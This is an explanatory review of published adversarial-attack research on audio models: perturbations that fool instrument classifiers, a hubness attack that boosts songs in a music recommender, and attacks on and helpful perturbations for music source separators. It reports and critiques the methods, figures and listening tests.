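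A 2015 attack on music genre classifiers altered the spectrogram and then converted it back to sound. This conversion is difficult because spectrogram frames overlap. In Prinz and Flexer's classifier, each sample belongs to about four frames, so changing one frame without adjusting its neighbours may produce a spectrogram that no waveform matches. Prinz and Flexer avoided this problem by treating the spectrogram calculation as the first layer of the network. Their program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each spectrogram cell and the derivative of each cell with respect to each sample, then combines them into one derivative per sample. The attack can therefore change the waveform directly, so every perturbation is valid audio.

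### Four ways to compute a perturbation

All four attacks use the loss that trained the classifier, the cross-entropy:

L(x, y) = −ln(probability that the classifier gives to label y for recording x)

The loss is 0.07 when the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.93, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. In the formulas below, y is the correct label, t is a wrong label the attacker chose, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which has one slope for each sample.

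The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

δ = λ · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every sample moves by the same amount λ in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label. This is the aligned perturbation from the linear example, with slopes in place of weights. The attack is untargeted. With a fairly large λ, it made a network misclassify 89 percent of handwritten digit images.

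Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times:

δₖ₊₁ = clip_ε( δₖ + η · sign(∇L(x + δₖ, y)) )

Here k counts the steps and η is the step size. The program recalculates the gradient at x + δₖ, the recording as altered so far, so it can follow the curve of the loss. The function clip_ε reduces any change larger than ε to ε, so the maximum norm of the perturbation stays within that limit. PGD starts from random noise within the same limit and is also untargeted.

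PGD's starting point seems to matter little. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual images and found that the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

The third attack comes from Carlini and Wagner, who designed it to make a speech recogniser transcribe any recording as a phrase of their choice. It worked for every recording and phrase they tried, and also on five-second clips of classical music with no speech in them. Prinz and Flexer's version is:

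total loss = ‖δₖ‖₂² + α · L(x + δₖ, t)

δₖ₊₁ = clip_ε( δₖ − η · sign(∇ total loss) )

The first term is the square of the L2 norm, so it keeps the perturbation small. The second is high while the classifier gives the chosen label t low probability. The minus sign makes the program step downhill, towards t, whereas FGSM and PGD step uphill, away from y. The weight α balances the two terms. With a larger α, the attack finds a working perturbation sooner, but the perturbation is louder. Carlini and Wagner's original attack tightens the limit on the perturbation after each success and tries again. Prinz and Flexer stopped at the first success, so their perturbations are probably louder than necessary.

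The multi-scale variant replaces the L2 norm with a comparison of spectrograms:

total loss = Σᵢ ( ‖Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ‖₁ + ‖log Xᵢ − log X̂ᵢ‖₁ ) + α · L(x + δₖ, t)

Xᵢ is a spectrogram of the original recording, X̂ᵢ is the corresponding spectrogram of the altered one, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all cells. The sum runs over six frame lengths, from 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) down to 64 (4 milliseconds). *Unsupervised Harmonic Parameter Estimation Using Differentiable DSP and Spectral Optimal Transport* (2023) explains that using several lengths is meant to combine the fine frequency detail of long frames with the sharper timing of short ones.

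The logarithm gives quiet parts of the sound more weight, as *A Review of Differentiable Digital Signal Processing for Music & Speech Synthesis* (2023) notes of similar losses. Raising one cell from 1 to 2 and another from 100 to 101 adds 1 to the plain difference in each case, but the logarithmic difference is 0.69 for the quiet cell and 0.01 for the loud one. This steers the program away from adding noise to near-silent passages, which neither the L2 norm nor the SNR does. The formula does not model masking, however, so it is cruder than the threshold that Qin and colleagues used.

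### What the attacks achieved

Prinz and Flexer tried many parameter settings for each attack, with at most 500 steps per clip. They then picked the setting with the highest average SNR among those that fooled the classifier on at least 150 of the 200 clips, and repeated the selection with a minimum of 180 clips. For the two targeted attacks, they drew a random target label for each clip and counted the attack as successful if the classifier predicted that label. The figures for all attacks except FGSM are averages over five runs.

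| Attack | Clips fooled (at least 150 required) | Accuracy afterwards | Mean SNR | Clips fooled (at least 180 required) | Accuracy afterwards | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 153 | 25.0% | −7.7 dB | 179 (its maximum) | 13.0% | −24.8 dB |
| PGD | 151.8 | 17.1% | 40.1 dB | 190.8 | 2.6% | 16.5 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner | 153.2 | 20.1% | 44.2 dB | 180.2 | 9.4% | 43.0 dB |
| Multi-scale Carlini-Wagner | 163.6 | 16.7% | 43.8 dB | 196.4 | 2.4% | 39.5 dB |

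The Carlini-Wagner attack cut accuracy from 83.5 to 20.1 percent with perturbations that averaged 44 dB below the recording, or about 0.6 percent of its amplitude. The multi-scale variant cut accuracy to 2.4 percent, or about five of 200 clips, with perturbations 39.5 dB below the recording, about 1 percent of its amplitude. White noise about 42 dB below the recording lowered accuracy only to 79 percent, so the classifier can evidently tolerate noise this loud when the noise isn't designed to mislead it.

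FGSM needed far more noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −7.7 dB, the perturbation has more than twice the amplitude of the recording. Prinz and Flexer report that the instruments were still recognisable at that level, but at −24.8 dB the clips were too distorted to be meaningful. FGSM's single step is evidently not enough here, and Carlini and Wagner had found the same when they tried to make a speech recogniser transcribe audio as phrases they had chosen.

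Both targeted attacks produced quieter perturbations than PGD, even though targeted attacks are harder. This is probably because they penalise the size of the perturbation and PGD doesn't. PGD begins with random noise as loud as ε allows, so raising ε to succeed on the most resistant clips also adds noise to clips that needed very little. This would explain why its SNR fell from 40 to 16.5 dB when Prinz and Flexer required 180 successes. The comparison therefore reflects these versions of the attacks more than any general difference between targeted and untargeted attacks.

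The accuracy and SNR columns describe different sets of clips. Where an attack failed, Prinz and Flexer counted the classifier's answer on the unaltered clip, so most of the 20.1 percent accuracy remaining under Carlini-Wagner comes from failed attacks. They averaged SNR over successful attacks only, so an attack can get a high SNR by succeeding only on easy clips. The most extreme setting of the multi-scale attack averaged 64 dB but fooled the classifier on only three clips.

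When the attacks succeeded, the classifier was much less confident in its answers. The average probability it gave to its chosen label was 0.93 on clean clips and between 0.44 and 0.49 on clips altered by the two targeted attacks. Confidence fell because the attacks stopped at the first success, when the perturbation had only just moved the clip across the boundary between two labels. Rejecting answers with a confidence below, say, 0.6 would catch many of these clips, but an attacker who knew about the threshold could continue past the first success and accept a louder perturbation.

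Prinz and Flexer call their perturbations almost imperceptible. They published sound examples but didn't run a listening test. They describe perturbations near 40 dB as either very hard to perceive or audible as faint high-frequency noise. Isolated notes often do little to mask such noise, so some listeners would probably hear it in a quiet room. Perturbations at 1 percent of the amplitude very probably meet the looser standard that a listener should still name the same instrument.

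### Turning every clip into an accordion

An attack with random targets might do well because some labels are easy to reach. When Prinz and Flexer allowed loud perturbations in the untargeted attacks, the classifier labeled more and more clips "gong", "harmonica" or "hi-hat", whatever the instrument. So they also ran the targeted attacks with one fixed target, the accordion, which had been among the hardest labels to reach.

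The classifier already labelled 12 of the 200 clips as accordion. Carlini-Wagner changed the label to accordion for 184 of the other 188, and the multi-scale variant did so for 181. The four clips on which Carlini-Wagner failed were of gongs and male singers. The median number of steps was 29 for Carlini-Wagner and 33 for the multi-scale variant, and the SNR averaged a little over 37 dB for both.

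The SNR varies widely between clips, with a standard deviation of nearly 11 dB. A clip one standard deviation below the mean has an SNR of about 27 dB, so the perturbation has almost 5 percent of the recording's amplitude. Some of the clips misclassified as accordion must therefore be noticeably noisy. Even so, the success rate shows that a faint perturbation can make the classifier label a drum, a guitar or a voice as an accordion.

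### How far the results reach

Prinz and Flexer attacked one small network, trained on 599 clips, using 200 clips. They used the same 200 clips to evaluate the classifier and to choose the attack settings, so the best figures in the table are somewhat optimistic. In a longer article, *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021) repeated the experiment with separate validation and test clips and got very similar results. This resolves the concern about reusing clips, but the small size of the network remains a limitation.

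An attack that works on a digital file may fail once the sound is played aloud and recorded. Carlini and Wagner's adversarial speech examples stopped working when they were played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded, and slight random noise could also undo them. Making the examples survive MP3 compression required about 15 dB more distortion. If attacks on instrument classifiers needed the same increase, a perturbation 44 dB below the signal would have to rise to 29 dB below it.

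Evidence from other musical tasks suggests that larger and newer models are vulnerable too. *MAIA* compared its own attack with PGD and Carlini-Wagner on a cover song identification model and a genre classifier. PGD succeeded on 82 and 85 percent of recordings respectively, and Carlini-Wagner on about 89 percent for both models. Listeners rated the quality of the altered recordings at only 3.1 to 3.4 out of 5, so the changes were audible. The genre figures need some caution because the paper lists an accuracy of 51 percent after an attack with an 89 percent success rate. If the attack fooled the model on 89 percent of all recordings, accuracy should be nearer 11 percent.

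*MAIA*'s own white-box attack finds the parts of the spectrogram that most influence the model's prediction, then uses a generative network to recreate only those parts while gradients steer the result towards a wrong prediction. The attack raised the success rate to about 93 percent and the quality scores to 3.8 and 4.0.

The Linz group to which Prinz belonged has also continued this line of work. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) adapted an attack closely related to PGD to networks that rate the emotions in film music. These networks output ratings instead of a label, so the attack increases the squared error of the ratings. None of this later work attacked an instrument classifier. Models such as PaSST, which must identify several instruments in a mixture, can reasonably be expected to be vulnerable to these attacks, but it did not test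 them.

### Boosting a song in a recommender

Fooling an instrument classifier brings an attacker little benefit. In 2020, Prinz and Flexer wrote that adversarial attacks "typically do not pose a security threat" in music analysis, and presented their own attacks as a way to examine what such systems have learned. The 2021 article changed that position with an attack on a music recommender, which an attacker would benefit from fooling.

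The recommender belonged to Soundpark, a site of the Austrian radio station FM4 where little-known artists could upload their music. For each song, it listed the five most similar songs in the catalogue. It judged similarity from the sound alone, in three stages:

1. It took the central two minutes of the song, cut them into short frames and reduced each frame to 20 numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which roughly describe the spectral envelope.
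2. It summarised all the frames with a Gaussian distribution, which records the average of the 20 numbers and how they vary together. The order of the frames is lost.
3. It compared two songs by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their Gaussians, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and recommended the five songs with the smallest divergence.

This recommender contains no trained network, but its calculations are smooth enough to have gradients, which are all that a Carlini-Wagner attack requires.

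The recommender also had a weakness known as hubness. In spaces with many dimensions, some points end up close to a very large number of others. Songs at such points, called hubs, appeared in many recommendation lists. Each song's list had five places, so a song appeared in five lists on average, but 644 of the 15,750 songs in the experiment appeared in more than 25. Another 5,631 songs, over a third of the catalogue, appeared in none.

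Prinz and colleagues exploited this by moving unpopular songs towards popular ones. For each song x, they found the nearest hub h and minimised

total loss = ‖δ‖₂² + α · D(G of x + δ, G of h)

where G is a song's Gaussian and D is the divergence. The altered song still sounds like itself, but its summary becomes more like the hub's, so it ends up close to many of the same songs. The program stopped when the altered song appeared in more than 25 lists, or after 500 steps.

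The attack turned 6,381 songs, 40.5 percent of the catalogue, into hubs at an average SNR of 39 dB. These songs then appeared in about 48 lists each. When Prinz and colleagues raised the hub threshold to 125 lists, the attack still succeeded for 14 percent of the songs. Songs that didn't become hubs usually gained recommendations too, and about 92 percent of the songs that had previously had none received some. The researchers report that the perturbations were often imperceptible and otherwise audible as high-frequency noise in quiet passages.

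These numbers apply to one cheating artist at a time, because the program compared each altered song with an otherwise unaltered catalogue. The 6,381 songs could not all have appeared in 48 lists each at once, because they would have filled over 300,000 places and the catalogue has only 78,750. Prinz and colleagues write of boosting "playcounts", but they measured recommendations, and the number of extra plays would depend on what visitors click. The attacker also needs to know the recommender's method and the Gaussians of the whole catalogue. In this case the method was documented and the music was freely available, but a commercial service would probably reveal neither.

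The attack nevertheless meets the usual conditions for a security problem. Anyone could upload a song to Soundpark, artists had a motive to get their songs recommended more often, and a song that moves up a list pushes others down. On a service that pays per play, the artist would earn more money. Prinz and colleagues therefore describe adversarial attacks as a potential "security issue" in music, which is a more cautious claim than saying they had broken a working service. The Soundpark recommender went offline at the start of 2021, when browsers stopped supporting Flash, which it depended on.

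A later paper, *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), confirmed that hubness made the attack so effective. It repeated the attack on 5,000 of the songs, with a success rate of 44.1 percent, and then replaced the recommender's distance measure with one that treats two songs as close only if most other songs are farther away from each of them. A hub fails this test with many of its neighbours because they have other songs much closer to them. The new measure reduced the number of hubs from 202 to three before any attack. Attacks adapted to it succeeded between 0.4 and 5.7 percent of the time. They reached 5.7 percent only without the penalty on loudness, at an average SNR of about 20 dB.

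## Attacks on music separators

An instrument classifier fails by returning a wrong label, but a source separator returns audio, which can be wrong by any amount, from a faint cymbal in the vocal stem to a vocal stem with hardly any voice in it. In 2020 it wasn't obvious that the methods that fool classifiers would also work on separators, because a classifier reduces a recording to a few numbers, while a separator has to expand its internal summary back into as many samples as it received.

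In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Source Separation*, Takahashi, Inoue and Mitsufuji (2020) tried these methods on two separators that were widely used at the time. They gave two reasons for the work. If inaudible noise can spoil a separated stem, then anything that depends on the stem, such as lyric recognition or transcription, can fail too. Musicians might also add such noise to stop other people from extracting and reusing parts of their songs.

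### An attack without labels

The attacks on instrument classifiers all needed a label, either the correct one or a wrong one chosen by the attacker. Takahashi and colleagues instead compare the separator's output with and without the perturbation. Their attack looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂, with C(δ) below a set limit

where x is the mixture, f(x) is the vocal stem that the separator extracts from it, and C is a measure of how large the perturbation is. In practice, a program minimises a loss by gradient descent:

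total loss = −‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂² + α · C(δ)

Neither formula contains the true vocals, so the attacker can work from a finished song and a copy of the separator, without the original multitrack or the separator's training songs.

Because the attack measures distance from the separator's own estimate, a large change could in principle improve the output. A very large change can't, because the estimate is already fairly close to the true stem. For example, if the error in the clean estimate has 0.45 times the amplitude of the voice and the attack moves the output by 1.2 times that amplitude, the new error must be at least 0.75 times the amplitude of the voice.

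Using the separator's own output as the reference also means that the attack has to start from a little noise. Without a perturbation, the two outputs are identical, so their distance is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is zero too. This may partly explain why FGSM, which takes only one step, did so badly. It lowered the SDR of Open-Unmix's vocals by about 0.4 dB however loud the perturbation was. PGD did much better, and plain gradient descent with 300 steps did better still at every noise level, so Takahashi and colleagues used gradient descent for the rest of their experiments.

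### A penalty that follows the music

Unlike an L2 limit, the masking threshold that Qin and colleagues used for speech keeps noise out of quiet passages, but it is laborious to compute and hard to optimise. Takahashi and colleagues replaced it with a much simpler penalty, which they call the short-term power ratio. They cut the mixture and the perturbation into short windows and add up the ratios of their amplitudes:

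C(δ) = Σₙ ‖δₙ‖₂ / ‖xₙ‖₂

Here δₙ and xₙ are the parts of the perturbation and the mixture in window n. Despite the name, the formula divides amplitudes, not powers. In a loud window where the music has amplitude 1, a perturbation of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the penalty. In a quiet window where the music has amplitude 0.02, the same perturbation adds 0.5, fifty times as much. Noise therefore adds the least to the penalty where the music is loud. In the paper's illustrated example, the perturbation is absent from the silence at the start of the song and grows when the music gets loud.

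The penalty does not account for frequency, so it is small for a high-pitched hiss under a loud bass note, even though the note barely masks the hiss. Its timing is also coarse, as it was in Qin and colleagues' method. In a follow-up study, two of the researchers used windows of 4,096 samples, which last 93 milliseconds.

Takahashi and colleagues tested the penalty on twelve listeners with nine six-second clips. In their form of hidden-reference test, listeners only had to pick the original from unlabelled clips, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

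| Penalty used | SNR of the altered mixture | SDR lost by the vocal stem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 28.8 dB | 5.25 dB | 75.9% |
| Short-term power ratio | 30.3 dB | 5.23 dB | 52.8% |

Assuming listeners guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard the L2 noise in about half the trials and the other noise in about 6 percent. The L2 noise was also 1.5 dB louder, but a difference that small is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

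This is better evidence than most attack papers offer, because the L2 result shows that these listeners could hear a perturbation of roughly this size when it was badly placed. But the sample is small. The paper reports 99 answers for each method, although both percentages match a total of 108 (twelve listeners times nine clips). A score of 57 out of 108 is compatible with a true rate of correct answers of about 43 to 62 percent, so listeners may have heard the better-hidden noise in up to a quarter of the trials.

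The clips in this listening test were noisier than those used for the study's main results, which have an SNR of about 37 dB. The perturbations in the main results are 7 dB quieter and should be even harder to hear, though the study didn't play them to listeners. The paper doesn't name the separator that the test clips were designed to attack. It was probably Open-Unmix, since Demucs lost more than 5.23 dB even at 37 dB.

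### How much the vocals lose

In the main experiment, Takahashi and colleagues attacked the vocal stem of the MUSDB18 test songs, using the publicly available trained Open-Unmix and Demucs models. They calculated the SDR over short segments, took the median for each song, and then the median over all songs. They also measured the signal-to-interference ratio (SIR), which compares the voice with leakage from other instruments and ignores other kinds of error.

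| Separator | What the attack altered | SNR | SDR loss | SIR loss | SDR loss if the noise is added to the clean stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Unmix | spectrogram | 37.0 dB | 2.66 dB | 3.72 dB | 0.01 dB |
| Open-Unmix | waveform | 36.7 dB | 2.50 dB | 4.14 dB | 0.04 dB |
| Demucs | waveform | 37.1 dB | 5.83 dB | 14.13 dB | 0.03 dB |

At 37 dB, the perturbation has about 1.4 percent of the mixture's amplitude. It nearly doubles the error energy in the vocals from Open-Unmix and almost quadruples it in those from Demucs. For Demucs, the leakage energy relative to the voice grows about 26-fold. No listeners rated the damaged stems, but a change that large is very likely audible.

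*Music Source Separation in the Waveform Domain* (Défossez, Usunier and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Demucs, reports that the two separators score 6.32 dB and 6.84 dB on vocals without an attack. Based on those scores, the attack would leave Demucs at about 1 dB, while a silent stem would score 0. The true figure may be a little lower, because the attacked copy may have been an earlier version of Demucs. A poster by Sony (2020) lists Demucs with an average of 5.58 dB over the four stems, instead of the 6.28 dB it reached later.

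Noise passing through the separator into the output does not explain the drop in the stem's SDR, as the last column of the table shows. Takahashi and colleagues extracted the vocals from the unaltered mixture and then added the perturbation to them. For Demucs, this lowered the SDR by only 0.03 dB.

A loss of 0.03 dB means that the error's energy grew by about 0.7 percent, while a loss of 5.83 dB means that it grew by about 283 percent. The second increase is roughly 400 times the first, or between 350 and 490 times given the rounding of the 0.03. Nearly all the damage therefore comes from what Demucs does with the altered mixture rather than from the noise itself.

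This comparison doesn't show that the noise had to be computed for Demucs. The obvious control would have been random noise at the input, at the same level, but the paper doesn't report one. The transfer experiments are a fairly good substitute. Noise of the same loudness computed for Open-Unmix lowered Demucs's performance by only 0.33 dB, so noise at this level evidently has little effect on Demucs when it isn't tailored to that model.

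Demucs was more accurate than Open-Unmix on clean songs but much easier to attack. One possible reason is that Open-Unmix estimates only magnitudes and uses them to filter the mixture, which limits what it can output. Another is that Demucs depends more on the exact waveform. Défossez and colleagues found that shifting a song by a few samples did more than shift Demucs's output by the same amount. Averaging its output over ten random shifts raised its mean SDR from 6.05 to 6.28 dB, but averaging did not help Open-Unmix. A network that is sensitive to such shifts may also be sensitive to small changes in individual samples, but no experiment has tested whether this explains the difference.

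The two rows for Open-Unmix compare ways of computing the perturbation. Prinz and Flexer had altered the waveform of each clip because an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any real sound. Takahashi and colleagues tried both methods. Altering the spectrogram and converting it back to audio did slightly more damage with slightly less noise, so the attack still worked after the conversion. The difference of 0.16 dB is too small to show that either method is better.

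### Effects on other stems and other separators

The attack aimed only at the vocals, but Takahashi and colleagues also measured what the same perturbations did to the other stems.

| Separator | Vocals (attacked) | Drums | Bass | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Unmix | 2.66 dB | 0.14 dB | 0.06 dB | 0.67 dB |
| Demucs | 5.83 dB | 1.30 dB | 0.09 dB | 3.19 dB |

The researchers suggest that instruments degrade more when their frequencies overlap with the voice. This fits the results for the bass, which hardly changes, and the "other" stem, which contains guitars and keyboards in the same range as a singer. It doesn't explain why every stem degrades more in Demucs than in Open-Unmix. The separators' designs probably contribute to this difference. Open-Unmix trains a separate network for each stem, so a perturbation computed for the vocal network affects the drum network only incidentally.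 Demucs produces all four stems with a single network. Défossez and colleagues had also noticed that Demucs tends to confuse vocals with "other" even without an attack.

In the transfer experiments, the researchers took perturbations computed for one separator and ran them through others. They added two networks as targets: a copy of Demucs trained on 150 extra songs, and Conv-TasNet, a speech separator that Défossez and colleagues had adapted to music. Like Demucs, Conv-TasNet works on the waveform. All the perturbations had an SNR of about 37 dB.

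| Perturbation computed on | Tested on | Kind of attack | SDR loss on vocals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | Demucs | white-box | 5.83 dB |
| Open-Unmix | Open-Unmix | white-box | 2.66 dB |
| Demucs | Demucs with extra training songs | grey-box | 1.20 dB |
| Demucs | Conv-TasNet | black-box | 0.52 dB |
| Open-Unmix | Demucs | black-box | 0.33 dB |
| Demucs | Open-Unmix | black-box | 0.19 dB |

Even with the same architecture, extra training songs removed most of the effect. Between different architectures, only 0.19 to 0.52 dB remained, and some of that may be what any noise of the same loudness would cause. Perturbations computed on Demucs degraded Conv-TasNet more than Open-Unmix, perhaps because Conv-TasNet is also a convolutional network that works on waveforms, but that is a single comparison. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found a similar pattern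 in speech denoisers, where hidden attacks on a version of Demucs had almost no effect on three other architectures.

Poor transfer is reassuring for anyone who relies on separated stems, but it is a problem for musicians who want to protect their songs, because they can't know which separator somebody will use. However, Takahashi and colleagues did not try to improve transfer. They computed each perturbation on one network and tested it on another, so the figures describe the simplest black-box attack and may understate what a more determined attacker could achieve.

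### Leaked instruments and the learned mask

When the attacks worked, the vocal stem lost some of the voice or gained sound from other instruments. Takahashi and colleagues observed no added noise unrelated to the song. But the loss function rewards any large change in the output, so a loud, steady hiss would have scored just as well.

The design of Open-Unmix explains its result, since the network multiplies the mixture by a mask and can only turn parts of it up or down. The researchers saw the same pattern with Demucs, which generates the waveform of each stem directly, and with MDenseNet, a spectrogram network that they ran without its usual filtering step. They therefore suggested that such networks learn to compute a mask internally, although they were not designed to. An attack would then corrupt this internal mask, which can only suppress the voice or let other instruments through.

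Demucs could work like this. Many of its layers split their channels in half and multiply one half by values between 0 and 1 computed from the other, which is already a kind of mask. Skip connections carry a detailed representation of the mixture to the layers that build the output. Défossez and colleagues point out that these two features together allow the network to represent masks, but they also say that it can do more, and that methods for synthesising music inspired its design.

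In *Examining the Mapping Functions of Denoising Autoencoders in Singing Voice Separation*, Mimilakis, Drossos and colleagues (2019) give some evidence that networks learn masks even when their design doesn't include one. They trained small networks to turn the magnitudes of a mixture directly into those of the singing voice. They then looked for a single matrix that approximated each trained network on about three seconds of music. Each entry in the matrix gives the influence of one input frequency on one output frequency. If only the diagonal entries matter, the network just turns each frequency up or down, as a mask does.

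The matrices had a strong diagonal, but how strong depended on how the researchers fitted them. For a four-layer network, a method that used the network's parameters put about five times as much relative weight on the diagonal as one that used only its inputs and outputs. Both matrices approximated the network about equally well, with an error of roughly an eighth of the output's energy. Mimilakis and colleagues trust the parameter-based method more because it accounts for the network's inner workings. Even with that method, the four-layer network had a weaker diagonal than a simpler one, so the finding may not extend to a network as deep as Demucs.

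Mocanu, Ricaud and Cernak (2020), in *Fast accuracy estimation of deep learning based multi-class musical source separation*, compared a small waveform separator with an ideal mask computed from the true stems. Songs that were hard for one were usually hard for the other, with a correlation of 0.96 for vocals and 0.46 for drums. They concluded that the network relies on something like a spectrogram. But this separator contains a mask by design, so the result is weak evidence about networks without one.

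Demucs's scores are evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis. After training on 150 extra songs, Demucs reached 7.60 dB on bass, while the ideal spectrogram mask reached 7.12 dB. A network that only estimated such a mask should not beat a mask computed from the true stems. If Demucs uses a mask, it must apply it to some representation of its own rather than to an ordinary spectrogram.

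Using a mask doesn't guarantee that the output is free of noise either. Conv-TasNet applies a mask to a learned representation, and Défossez and colleagues heard static between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz in its stems, as well as hollow instrument attacks and missing notes. *Music Separation Enhancement with Generative Modeling* (2022) reports that waveform separators tend to add high-frequency noise even without an adversarial attack. These networks can therefore produce sounds that aren't in the mixture, whether or not they use masks.

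The leakage may have a simpler explanation, since separators already let other instruments into the vocals on ordinary songs. When 38 listeners rated stems for contamination by other instruments, with 5 meaning none, Demucs's vocals scored 3.02 and the true vocals 4.81. An attack that follows the gradients may make the network's most common error worse. The loss is also highest for the change with the most energy, and in most pop songs the accompaniment has more energy than the voice. Letting the accompaniment through therefore changes the output efficiently, whatever the network does internally.

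Takahashi and colleagues present the learned mask as a hypothesis, and there is still little evidence for it. Their paper only partly measures the observation behind it. The large loss of SIR confirms that other instruments leaked in, but the paper reports no separate score for artefacts, which would show how much new sound the network created. A more direct test would be to try to make a separator output a sound that isn't in the mixture.

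### Perturbations that improve separation

The same method can also help a separator. In Takahashi and Mitsufuji (2021), in *Amicable Examples for Informed Source Separation*, the person who computes the perturbation has the true stems, as a producer does before releasing a song. The loss becomes

total loss = ‖f(x + δ) − y‖₂² + α · C(δ)

where y stands for the true stems and C is again the power-ratio penalty. The program now moves the separator's output towards the true stems instead of away from its own estimate. The listener gets an ordinary-sounding song that one particular separator can take apart more accurately. Takahashi and Mitsufuji call such a song an amicable example.

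They expected helpful perturbations to be harder to find than attacks. An attack can move the output in any direction away from the correct one, but a helpful perturbation has to reach one specific result. The possible improvement is also limited because the error can't fall below zero, whereas an attack can keep increasing it.

The perturbations were computed for UMX-HQ, a version of Open-Unmix trained on uncompressed songs, using ten-second clips from the 50 MUSDB18 test songs. Each search began with faint random noise and took 300 steps. The scores below are averages over the four stems. D3Net is a convolutional network that works on spectrograms.

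| Separator | Original mixture | With the perturbation for UMX-HQ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMX-HQ | 5.24 dB | 7.21 dB | 1.97 dB |
| Open-Unmix | 5.20 dB | 6.10 dB | 0.90 dB |
| Demucs | 5.09 dB | 5.16 dB | 0.07 dB |
| D3Net | 5.63 dB | 5.66 dB | 0.03 dB |

The abstract gives an average gain of 2.23 dB, which doesn't match the 1.97 dB in these results. Either figure means that the perturbation removed more than a third of the error's energy. The program used the true stems, so the perturbation carries information that the separator could not have extracted from the mixture, and the gain doesn't show that UMX-HQ could have done this well without that information.

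The listening test used louder perturbations than the main attack experiment. At an SNR of 27.8 dB, their amplitude was about 4 percent of the mixture's. Forty audio engineers compared five altered clips with the originals at each of two noise levels. They identified the original 51 percent of the time at 27.8 dB and 49 percent at 30.1 dB. With 200 answers per level, the true rate could be about seven points higher or lower. Engineers are suitable listeners, but the test included no poorly hidden noise for comparison, so its sensitivity is unknown.

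MP3 encoding at 256 kilobits per second left the gain nearly unchanged, and at 128 kilobits per second the gain was still 1.57 dB. By contrast, Carlini and Wagner's attacks on speech recognition had to be much louder to survive MP3. But Takahashi and Mitsufuji compressed only helpful perturbations, and it is unknown whether quieter harmful ones at 37 dB would survive as well.

Helpful perturbations transfer to other models as poorly as harmful ones do. Open-Unmix got almost half the benefit that UMX-HQ did, because the two have the same architecture and were trained on versions of the same recordings that differ only at high frequencies. Demucs and D3Net got almost no benefit.

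To affect several separators, Takahashi and Mitsufuji included more than one in the loss:

total loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · ‖fᵢ(x + δ) − y‖₂² + α · C(δ)

The perturbation helps separator i when the weight wᵢ is positive and harms it when wᵢ is negative. One experiment combined UMX-HQ with the copy of Demucs trained on extra songs. When both weights were positive, UMX-HQ gained 1.63 dB and Demucs 2.09 dB, at an SNR of 29.2 dB. When the weight for Demucs was negative, UMX-HQ still gained 1.62 dB, but Demucs's average over the four stems fell by 6.21 dB, from 6.56 to 0.35 dB, which is barely better than silence.

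UMX-HQ did equally well whether the noise helped or harmed Demucs. The two networks are apparently sensitive to largely different changes, which would also explain the poor transfer. Someone with both networks could still affect both at once. Because noise transfers poorly, a good result from one separator is no evidence that a song is free of adversarial noise.

### What is known about newer separators

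There appears to be no published attack on HT-Demucs, BS-RoFormer or any separator that takes text prompts. The figures above all concern older models that are now far behind the best. Related research has mostly addressed other tasks. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Separation Systems* (Trinh, Moh and Moh, 2022) attacks systems that separate speakers, and *My Music My Choice* adds noise to songs to prevent voice cloning.

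A white-box attack on HT-Demucs or BS-RoFormer should be straightforward to run, since trained copies of both are public. Both would probably lose some separation quality, because neither higher accuracy nor a newer architecture protects a network by itself. The size of the loss is harder to guess. HT-Demucs still has a waveform branch, like Demucs, and BS-RoFormer's complex mask gives it more freedom over its output than Open-Unmix has.

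Losses in decibels would not be directly comparable either. If Demucs started at 6.84 dB, the attack added an error with about 59 percent of the voice's energy, which lowered its score by 5.83 dB. The same added error would lower the score of a separator that started at 10 dB by about 8.4 dB, although its final stem would still be slightly better than Demucs's. A fair comparison would need the score after the attack as well as the loss.

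The transfer results may not apply to current models. Open-Unmix and Demucs have little in common, whereas many recent separators are variants of BS-RoFormer, often built from the same public checkpoints. A perturbation computed for one of them might therefore affect the others more than the black-box figures from 2020 suggest.

Text-prompted separators pose a further problem for an attacker. *SAM Audio* (2025) lets the user describe the wanted sound in words, point to it in a video or mark when it occurs. The output depends on the prompt as well as the recording, and an attacker who alters a song before release can't know whether somebody will later ask for "vocals", "female singer" or "everything except the drums". The perturbation would have to work for many prompts, which may require more noise than an attack on a fixed vocal stem.

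## Whether an attacker can choose what a separator outputs

Choosing what a separator outputs means making it produce a particular result, such as the singer singing different words or a trumpet that nobody played. Takahashi and colleagues ruined vocal stems without choosing what they would contain. Takahashi and Mitsufuji did steer a separator towards chosen outputs, but these were the true stems, which were already in the mixture.

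The helpful perturbations also had a target close to the separator's normal output, whose error had only about 30 percent of the true stems' energy. A sound that isn't in the song is much further from that output. If it is as loud as the normal output and unrelated to it, the difference between the two has twice the target's energy, which is an SDR of −3 dB. To reach the 7 dB that the helpful perturbations achieved, the attack would have to remove nine tenths of the difference's energy.

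No one appears to have published an attempt to make a music separator output a sound that is absent from the song. The closest evidence comes from speech denoisers, also called speech enhancers, which remove background noise from a voice. This is source separation with one wanted source, and the networks are often similar. *Real Time Speech Enhancement in the Waveform Domain* (2020), for example, adapts Demucs into a denoiser. Unlike music separators, denoisers have learned only one kind of source, and listeners can check their output by writing down the words, which isn't possible with a guitar part.

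### Ruining speech with hidden noise

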